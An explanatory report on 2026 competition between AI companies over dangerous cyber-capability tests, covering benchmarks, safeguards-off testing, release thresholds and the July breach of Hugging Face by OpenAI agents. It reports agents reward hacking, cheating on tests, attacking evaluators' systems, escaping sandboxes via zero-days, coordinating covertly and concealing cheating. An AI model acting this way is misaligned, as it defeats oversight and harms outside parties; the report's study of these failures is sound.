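# Competition between AI companies to show what their agents can do in dangerous tests, and its effect on safety

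## What is an adversarial capability test, and why are the safeguards turned off?

An adversarial capability test measures how well an AI system can do something harmful. Researchers instruct the system to carry out a harmful task, most often breaking into a computer, in an environment they have built for the test, and record how far it gets. The systems tested are agents, which are AI models that work towards a goal over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests during a model's development and before its release, because an agent that can find flaws in a program to repair them can usually also find flaws to attack.

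Developers do much of the testing themselves, but they also work with outside firms. Irregular, a testing laboratory, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, publish their own results. University groups design some of the public tests, sometimes with company researchers as co-authors. Outside organisations that test a developer's models are called third-party evaluators.

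### A simple task, from instruction to score

The simplest format is the capture-the-flag task, which testers borrowed from competitions for human hackers. The flag is a string of characters hidden in a vulnerable system, and submitting it solves the task.

Suppose testers set up a small recipe-sharing website on one machine as the target. They give the agent the web server's address and tell it to find a flag in a file on the server and submit it. The agent also gets a command line on a second machine, ordinary programming tools and a time limit. The testers don't show it the server's files or the program that will mark its answer.

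The agent opens the site and finds that the address of each recipe page ends in a file name. It requests a different file, one outside the recipe folder. A well-made server would refuse, but the testers built a flaw into this one, so it returns whatever file a visitor names. After a few wrong guesses about where the flag is, the agent finds the right file and submits the string it contains. The marking program compares the string with the stored flag and records a pass. Agents rarely take the same path twice, so the testers repeat the task, perhaps ten times. If seven runs succeed, the score is 70%. The testers also keep a transcript of every command, though it does not affect the score.

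The scope of a test is the set of systems and actions it permits. Here the agent is allowed to send anything to the recipe server and do anything on its own machine. It is not allowed to touch the marking program, the testers' other machines or anything on the internet. Some of these limits may be stated only in the instruction. The testers enforce the rest with a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from real systems.

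### Exploit-writing benchmarks and cyber ranges

The recipe server tests one skill on a small, artificial target, whereas exploit-writing benchmarks use flaws from real software. An exploit is a working attack built on a flaw, and even experienced human researchers can fail to turn a flaw into one. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a program's source code, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must use these to build an attack that runs commands it has no permission to run. A captured flag again marks success, but another AI agent also reads the transcript and judges whether the attack used the supplied flaw. Depending on the model, only 36% to 83% of captured flags passed this second check, and in many of the other cases the agent had found a different way in.

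The software flaws used in such a benchmark are usually already known and fixed. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about when someone finds or uses it, so no fix exists yet. Finding zero-days is harder and more dangerous than exploiting known flaws.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks on which an agent can attempt an attack of many steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) explains that AISI built its ranges because even expert capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, whereas a real intrusion involves dozens of steps across several machines. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. An agent that doesn't finish the attack still gets credit for the steps it completed. The ranges had no active defenders, and agents were not penalized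 for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether a model that succeeded there could attack a well-defended network.

### Reward hacking

A marking program checks something simpler than what the testers care about, and agents exploit the difference to get high scores in ways the task's designers did not intend. This is called reward hacking. In December 2025, CAISI published a harmless example, which it found by searching the transcripts of its own tests for cheating. An OpenAI model, o4-mini, had to fix a bug that made an internal check in a program fail. It disabled the check without fixing the bug, and the program then passed its tests.

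Agents can cheat on capture-the-flag tasks too. CAISI caught GPT-5, another OpenAI model, looking up published walkthroughs of old competition tasks and submitting the flags it found there. Successful cheating was fairly rare in these transcripts, and failed attempts were much more common. Cheating usually results in a misleading score, but an agent skilled at breaking into computers may break into someone else's to cheat. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to a test.

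### Why testers remove the safeguards

A released model has at least two kinds of protection. It is trained to refuse certain requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, check its inputs and outputs and block those that look dangerous. Safeguards-off testing means testing a version of the model that refuses fewer requests or runs without these filters.

Wang and colleagues measured how the filters affect a model's score. They ran their main experiments through programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic switch off filters for approved security researchers. The models' trained refusals stayed in place, and GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the 898 tasks on safety grounds. They then switched OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, one of the two strongest models in the study, and it wrote no exploits. In 88.2% of cases the filters stopped the agent before it had used any tools, and in the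 rest it only explored its environment.

That result accurately describes the public product, but it can't be used to estimate what the model could do for someone who got past the filters. People try to get past them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what its safeguards forbid. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Filters would catch some of the requests that the models didn't refuse. Still, a company that wants to know how much harm a determined misuser could do has to assume that someone will eventually get through.

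Testers want an upper bound on ability, and removing safeguards is only part of how they pursue it. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template from a non-profit evaluator, lists several methods: trying different versions of the software that connects the model to its tools, training the model to use those tools, and reading transcripts for simple mistakes that hide a real ability. Elicitation also depends on how much time and computing power the model gets. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had let agents reason at far greater length than its products allow, to measure their maximum ability. On the UK AISI's ranges, performance was still rising at the largest budget the institute tried.

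None of this quite establishes an upper bound on what an agent can do. Success proves that an agent can do a task, but an agent may fail only because nobody prompted it in the right way or gave it enough time. OpenAI's safety policy therefore treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, agrees but argues that an upper bound was the whole purpose of testing. The models being tested also change. A month after its first report, AISI found that a newer version of the same Anthropic model completed the corporate range in six out of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version.

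Testers are therefore under constant pressure to use better tools, run tests for longer and reduce refusals, and they would be even if there were only one AI company.

### From a score to a release decision

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's own safety policy demands stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for cybersecurity:

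- A model is "High" if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before outside release.
- A model is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal alone. Safeguards must then be in place during development too, and the 2025 text commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what they should be.

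No score triggers either level automatically. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A committee of the board oversees the decision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the framework was under revision.

Astra went through this process in the late summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of tests it could no longer rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and said that government agencies and selected outside organisations would also test the model. Astra later scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws.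 Because those flaws might have appeared in the model's training data, OpenAI assembled 20 more recent ones from V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two zero-days. In further tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

On 1 September OpenAI declared that the model had met the Critical threshold. Two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model with added protections and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The test results changed the date and terms of the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI itself had set the threshold, judged whether the model met it and decided that the safeguards were good enough.

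### Why the test is itself hazardous

In an adversarial capability test, testers instruct a capable agent to attack after deliberately removing some of the layers of safeguards that guard against harmful acts in ordinary use. Safety then depends on containment, meaning the isolation, monitoring and ability to stop a run that keep the test from affecting the outside world.

Models behave very differently without the layers that surround them in a public product. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. Elicitation increases the tendency. The longer OpenAI let its agents work, the more likely they were to start probing the sandbox.

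Sandboxes are also not always fully sealed. Agents need software packages to do their work, so OpenAI gave them an internal server that supplied packages without internet access. The agents escaped by exploiting zero-days in that server. An agent capable enough to need testing for zero-days may also be able to find one in its own sandbox. OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that a High-level model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. More realistic tests may add to the danger, since realistic targets tend to have more connections to other systems. David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, told Axios that agents under test try to reach the cloud systems they run on, using whatever keys they can find. His firm sells AI-driven attack testing, so his claim calls for some caution, but OpenAI's account of its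 own agents is similar.

The reasons for removing filters don't justify removing monitors. A filter can record what it would have blocked without blocking it, and OpenAI ran filters this way in some of its Astra tests. By November 2026 the company held that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training without live internet access, several nested barriers around each run, monitoring of agents that use tools, and teams of the company's strongest models that keep trying to break out.

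### Other dangerous abilities

Companies also test for harm in fields other than cybersecurity. The same OpenAI framework sets thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons. It lists two forms of sabotage, deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards, as subjects for research because they do not yet meet its criteria for close tracking. The framework does not cover persuasion, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns to the company's rules on model behaviour and product use.

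Most of the public evidence still comes from cyber tests, for practical reasons. An agent can carry out the whole harmful act inside a computer, and a program can check at once whether it worked. The High threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps a person with basic training make a known weapon, and nobody can test that by letting the person finish the weapon. Failures in cyber tests also show up differently, because another organisation may find an intruder in its systems if an agent gets out of the test environment.

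### One score, two uses

A high score in a cyber test is a warning. Wang and colleagues write that higher scores on their benchmark mean stronger exploitation abilities or risks, not necessarily better or safer models. But defenders pay for the same ability, because a model that can break into a system can show its owner what to repair.

CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, which covers the model's November 2026 launch, reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. A regulator would see these figures as grounds for the Critical rating and for selling the model only to vetted customers, but those customers would see the same figures as the reason to buy it.

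## Are AI companies competing on the results of these tests?

A race on dangerous capability is a rivalry in which companies try to outdo each other on tests of harmful ability, and in which the rivalry changes what they test, build or publish. High scores from two companies don't establish a race, because each might have published the same score if the other had not existed. Four kinds of conduct would point to one:

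- A company ranks its model's attacking ability against a rival's in its launch material.
- It times a release to answer a rival's release.
- It works harder to raise a score than its safety decision requires.
- It trains its models to do well on the tests themselves.

Anyone can look for rankings in launch documents, but companies make decisions about timing, effort and training internally, so outsiders mostly have to infer them.

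### The releases of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use it to find flaws in important software, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It claimed the highest scores of any model so far on several coding tests, but in cybersecurity it compared Mythos Preview only with its own Claude Opus 4.6.

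A week later, on 14 April, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that it had trained to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI also expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for verified security workers. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) presented the release as a response to Anthropic, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) read it the same way.

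Both inferred a motive from the dates. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) names no rival and explains the release as preparation for more capable OpenAI models due in the following months. The access programme had started in February, and OpenAI had been testing its models' cyber abilities since 2023. OpenAI had probably begun work on the release before Anthropic's announcement, because a week is very little time to train a model and arrange vetted access to it. It could still have chosen the release date in response to the announcement.

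OpenAI's next release fits poorly with the idea of a race for the top score, because the company didn't present the new model as a major advance in cyber capability. On 7 May, OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) says the preview was "not intended to significantly increase cyber capability beyond GPT‑5.5" and recommends the ordinary GPT-5.5 for most security work.

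In June both companies began to compare themselves with rivals. On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, for vetted defenders. Anthropic called Mythos 5 the strongest cybersecurity model in the world, according to The Hacker News (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the company's claim that the new model outscored competitors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark. Anthropic's launch post included a table comparing the model's results with those of other leading models.

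OpenAI released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber later that month. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported that the model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. In CyberGym, an agent tries to crash a program by exploiting a known flaw.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, it called the model "our most capable model yet for cybersecurity". It also said that on ExploitBench the model was "competitive with Mythos Preview using only ~1/3 of the output tokens". Tokens are the units of text that a model produces. Anthropic had already replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5. OpenAI's own chart, reproduced by the technology news site The Decoder, showed Mythos 5 still ahead at around 80%, though without comparable data on token use.

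OpenAI did not control the whole timetable. According to its safety documentation for the model, it started with a small group of partners because the US government asked it to. Safety concerns also shaped the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, well above the 78% that The Decoder reported for Mythos 5. But OpenAI also checked that perfect score against fresh flaws, which it would have had little reason to do if it cared only about its rank.

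The two companies' access programmes also became more alike. On 6 October Anthropic divided its programme for security professionals into three tiers, after OpenAI had introduced tiers in April. But Anthropic had also announced plans for such a programme in April, and security customers may simply have wanted the same thing from both companies.

### What the main tests found

AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network offers the cleanest comparison between the companies, because one government body designed it, ran it and published the scores. In April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16, as AISI reported. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10 attempts, against 6 of 10 for the newer version of Mythos Preview, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous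 AI cyber capability advancing?*

Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap of three or more roughly a quarter of the time. A second range, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems, adds some support for Anthropic's lead. The newer Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, when no other model had finished it.

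ExploitGym is much larger, with 898 tasks, of which 520 concern ordinary programs, 185 concern V8 and 193 concern the Linux kernel. University researchers designed it, and partners at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, arranged access to models and helped run some experiments. In the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, each agent had one attempt of up to two hours at each task, with the target software's standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120.

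The models were not tested under exactly the same conditions. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview experiments, and the model received extra written instructions. Scoring also differed. For most models, two AI judges decided whether the attack had used the intended flaw, and people decided the cases where the judges disagreed. Anthropic's runs had a single judge, Claude Opus 4.6. When the researchers compared that judge with human experts on 58 cases, it twice accepted an attack on the wrong flaw. At that rate it would have given Mythos Preview about five undeserved successes, too few to explain a lead of 37. The extra instructions are harder to rule out as an explanation, because only a rerun with identical prompts would show how much they helped.

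The size of the lead, and in one case its direction, also depends on what one counts:

| What counts as success on ExploitGym | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Using the intended flaw, defences off | 157 | 120 |
| Capturing the flag by any route | 226 | 210 |
| Using the intended flaw, Linux kernel tasks only | 12 | 22 |
| Repeating a success with defences switched on | 45 | 21 |

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) objected to several of ExploitGym's choices. They argued that a time limit penalises a model whose provider responds slowly, and that switching off defences changes the skill being tested. They also distrusted AI judges. Their own benchmark uses 41 known V8 flaws with every standard defence in place. The agent sees the fix for the flaw and has 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. A program then checks how many of 16 stages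 the agent has reached, from running the flawed code to executing its own commands.

Mythos Preview reached the last stage on 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 reached it on none under the same conditions, and on one when it ran in OpenAI's own command-line software. Mythos Preview's lead was only about 4 to 3 on ExploitGym, an easier test of a similar skill. Lee and Brumley had access to Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement. They released full transcripts for the public models, so outsiders can't inspect Mythos Preview's attempts the way they can inspect GPT-5.5's.

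ExploitBench percentages also need careful reading. The Decoder gave Mythos Preview 69%, although 18 of 41 is only 44%. The 69% is apparently the average share of the 16 stages that the model reached. Epoch AI, a research organisation, takes the same measure from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

Epoch AI also combined about fifteen cyber tests into a single index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% uncertainty range: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The two ranges overlap. Epoch AI's July update, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), showed GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend too.

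The index draws on scores from AISI, university groups, security firms and the AI companies themselves, and these publishers count success differently. AISI averages single attempts. OpenAI counts a capture-the-flag task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and Anthropic allows eight attempts on a test of attacks on financial programs. Epoch also found that some people had judged GPT-5.5 equal to Mythos Preview because they used results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

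Anthropic probably had the stronger attacking model in the spring of 2026, though the margin depended heavily on the test. Small leads are much weaker evidence that one model is better. GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym by 1.8 percentage points, or about 27 of 1,507 tasks. Epoch estimated that around 5% of the benchmark's tasks have descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw, and it regarded the benchmark as essentially saturated.

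### Cheating and the reliability of scores

Agents that break a test's rules make rankings even less reliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used an AI monitor to search records of cyber tests for cheating, meaning shortcuts that went outside a task's scope or broke its rules. All five models in the study, from OpenAI and Anthropic, attempted to cheat without being prompted to.

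GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 14.1% of runs, and Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs. AISI treats these figures as minimums because its monitor may have missed cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI concluded that training methods matter as well as ability.

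Some agents searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked machines outside the test or probed the marking software for the answer. In one case AISI had accidentally set an unsolvable task, and the agent ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. CAISI discovered that agents had found a solution without any attack, in a configuration file that its testers had left within reach.

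The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning did not always reveal the cheating either. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

AISI has people read transcripts before it publishes a capability score, and it believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. These checks make its range scores more trustworthy, but AISI warned that faster releases could leave outside evaluators too little time to do them.

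METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, not cyberattacks, to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimate then depended on how METR treated those runs:

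- Counting them as failures, its standard method, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, though the model was the same. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

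METR's post also shows the limits of outside testing. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR said it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Effort and training

A company could compete without mentioning a rival, by putting extra work into its scores. Outsiders can't easily identify extra work, because a test of maximum ability has no natural stopping point. A company that doubles an agent's computing budget may want a higher score or a better estimate of the danger, and it would run the same experiment for either reason. To tell which reason applied, an outsider would need to know when the company had enough evidence for its safety decision and whether it kept testing after that.

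There is more evidence of training for this kind of work. OpenAI described GPT-5.4-Cyber as "purposely fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities". The full GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, according to Neowin, more than twice the 17.5% that the best model achieved in the original paper. The two results are comparable only if OpenAI used the same settings as the paper, because, as Wang and colleagues noted, more attempts, more computing power or better instructions could raise a model's score.

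The evidence mostly suggests that models have improved at security work, rather than mainly learning particular benchmarks. A model that had done the latter should do well on a benchmark's public tasks and badly on fresh ones. Models from both companies improved on ranges that AISI ran itself, outside the companies' control. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on the testing firm's hardest private tasks rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. It attributes the rise to better reasoning, better training data and better tools around the models.

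Public tests are nevertheless easy to beat for a company that trains for them. David Slater of Armadin told Axios that his firm's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and help from human experts. The claim suits his business, and even if it is true, it shows only that a company could train for these tests quickly, not that OpenAI or Anthropic did.

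### Contests with rules

Some competition in hacking is organized deliberately rather than arising from product launches. In 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automated systems attacked and defended software on a closed network. Anthropic cited that contest in April 2026 to show how far AI had come.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, awarded more points for successfully fixing a software flaw than for finding one. Teams built systems that searched open-source software for flaws, many of them planted by the organisers, and fixed what they found without human help. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the contest.

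Crowdsourced trials use competition between teams to better measure what AI can do. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, opened two capture-the-flag hacking competitions to AI teams and paid $7,500 in prizes. The prizes gave outsiders a reason to do the work of getting the best performance out of AI systems, which evaluators usually do themselves. The best AI entries finished in the top 5% of about 400 teams in one event and the top 10% of about 8,000 in the other.

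The organisers of these contests choose the targets, set the limits and score everyone the same way. They can also reward repair over attack. In a product launch, each company chooses which tests to report, how long its agent works and which version of a rival's agent to compare it with. The contests are therefore evidence that rivalry over hacking skill can be useful and orderly, but they offer little evidence about whether AI companies are racing outside them.

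### The case that companies are not racing

Companies' safety policies could also explain most of the conduct described so far, because they require companies to measure cyber ability whether or not they have competitors. In the safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI used its tests to explain why the model did not reach the Critical level. OpenAI reported that the model could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits, but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target without help. A higher score on those tests would have brought stricter obligations.

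Some companies also publish scores that don't improve their rank, which suggests that rank isn't their only concern. Epoch's index includes CyScenarioBench, a test by Irregular in which an agent must complete a whole attack. Anthropic reported 36.7% for Mythos 5, while Meta and Google reported 0% for Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro, respectively.

Governments want the results too. The trade publication SecurityWeek linked the phased release of GPT-5.6 to an executive order that lets the US government assess the national security risks of advanced models. Axios reported that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring those models' capabilities. A company without cyber results ready would have struggled to answer the agencies.

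Another reason is that defenders need offensive skills. A software maker with a long list of suspected flaws has to decide which to fix first, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and serious. In an example from OpenAI's May post, a user asks for an attack based on a published flaw to check that a repair has worked. The standard GPT-5.5 refuses, while the version for verified defenders writes the attack. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run it against a live target.

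Defenders also need to know what cyber abilities attackers will have. Epoch reported estimates from AISI and Irregular that GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, had cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic models from four to seven months earlier. If that delay holds, tests of today's restricted models give defenders several months' warning. Epoch cautioned that the delay may not hold, because Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol had broken the earlier trend.

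The newest models' benefit to defenders is less certain. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Epoch pointed out that the partners had also started spending far more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought Mythos Preview's clearest advantage in this work was that it usually raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

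The defensive case explains why companies test, why they remove safeguards and why they give some customers permissive models. It explains the rankings less well. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do to a target, so the company doesn't need Anthropic's score to decide whether its own model has crossed a threshold. The comparison is sales information, because a defender needs it to choose between two products.

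Rankings are the only publicly documented sign of a race. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named the other in the cyber announcements of April and May, but by the end of June both were publishing comparisons of their scores with competitors'. The claim that OpenAI timed its releases to answer Anthropic is based on release dates and commentators' interpretations of them. Training for cyber work is documented, but only the companies' internal records could confirm suspicions that they train for the tests themselves or put in more effort than a safety decision needs.

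## Does a company gain by showing that its model is dangerous?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable English prose, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk. Critics called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. People again suspected a publicity stunt in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

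### Was the July intrusion a stunt?

People who said the intrusion was marketing claimed either that OpenAI had staged or invented it, or that the break-in was real but OpenAI had described it in a way that helped its business. They often made both claims at once.

The claim that the incident was staged came mostly from anonymous commenters. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton quotes a Bluesky user who called the story "basically a marketing pitch", because a private company that depends on investment was claiming to own a secret and immensely powerful model. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, though some presumably came from people rejecting the claim.

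Most of the critics who gave their names said that OpenAI had presented its own failure in a way that made it look good. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's statement was a PR announcement first and an apology second. He thought the real story was that OpenAI had reduced the model's guardrails, run it in a poor sandbox and failed to watch it. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, complained that OpenAI got to show off a frightening ability while appearing responsible. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, said that talk of a model "going rogue" shifted the blame from the company to the model.

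Combs reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected to the word "partnership" in the announcement. She said Hugging Face had caught an intruder that turned out to be OpenAI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, said that if a chemical company announced that an unusually potent product had eaten through its container, nobody would admire the chemical. None of these five critics claimed that OpenAI had staged the break-in.

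In reply to the claim that OpenAI staged the attack, Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, said that OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for several days, and that law enforcement had become involved. The dates support him. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew whose agent was responsible, and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. If OpenAI had staged the attack, either Hugging Face joined in and misled the police, or OpenAI deliberately broke into another company for publicity. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that such a break-in would be a serious crime. *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* (Weiß, 2026) quotes Rob Miles, who thought it obvious that nobody advertises a product by admitting that it commits felonies.

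The attack is very unlikely to have been staged. OpenAI may have missed it because, as Martin Alderson suggested, the company was probably running a huge number of tests at once, with almost unlimited budgets, on several versions of the model (summarised in Willison, 2026, *The first known runaway AI agent*). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside investigators who spent six days on OpenAI's premises, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that its agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack.

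These replies are much weaker against the claim about framing. Newton considered it briefly and doubted that any benefit could outweigh the risk of a model that its maker can't control. But that compares the benefit of publicity with the harm of the accident, which had already happened when OpenAI wrote its announcement. OpenAI still had to decide how much to admit and how to describe it.

Mowshowitz argues more convincingly that the details made OpenAI look incompetent, and that a company seeking admiration would have left them out. But some of the worst details only came out later, including that an agent had been loose for more than a week before OpenAI noticed. The first announcement admitted that OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its filters, but it also called the test environment "highly isolated" and described the attack as a series of things the models did.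 Hutchins noted that hacking is a crime only if done knowingly, so an account in which the model acted on its own could help OpenAI legally as well as commercially.

### Gains and costs

A company gains most directly from security customers. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that foreign governments and businesses clamoured for access so that they could secure their own code. The US government approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. But these organisations had a practical use for the model, so their demand is weak evidence that fear helped sell it.

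The effect on investors is harder to see. Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion around the time it was warning about Mythos, but its sales were growing fast and it might have done so without the warnings. Showing that a model is dangerous might also attract recruits who want to work on the strongest systems or on making them safe, but that is conjecture.

Anthropic's opponents emphasize the influence over policy that a company can gain. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it used fear to obtain rules that suited it. Anthropic does help write rules. It worked with the government on the approach in the June 2026 executive order on AI, and has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft an industry standard for judging jailbreaks. But Anthropic wants binding rules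 for all frontier developers, including itself, and by June its warnings had not won over the administration.

The July intrusion did OpenAI considerable harm. Representative Greg Casar called for public hearings and wanted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify under oath. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that other AI executives pressed for a fuller account. A federal investigation of the large AI companies also became public in the autumn. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI permanently deactivated the unreleased model involved and paused training.

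The incident even promoted competing products. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models, but their filters blocked the material, so the company used GLM 5.2, the freely downloadable Chinese model. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and organisations to promote open tools for defence. Mowshowitz blames Hugging Face for not applying to the access programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for defenders.

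### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had faced more serious consequences a month earlier. Within days of Fable 5's launch in June, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round the cyber filters that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about another subject. Officials encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading companies' models, but the next day the government acted only against Anthropic.

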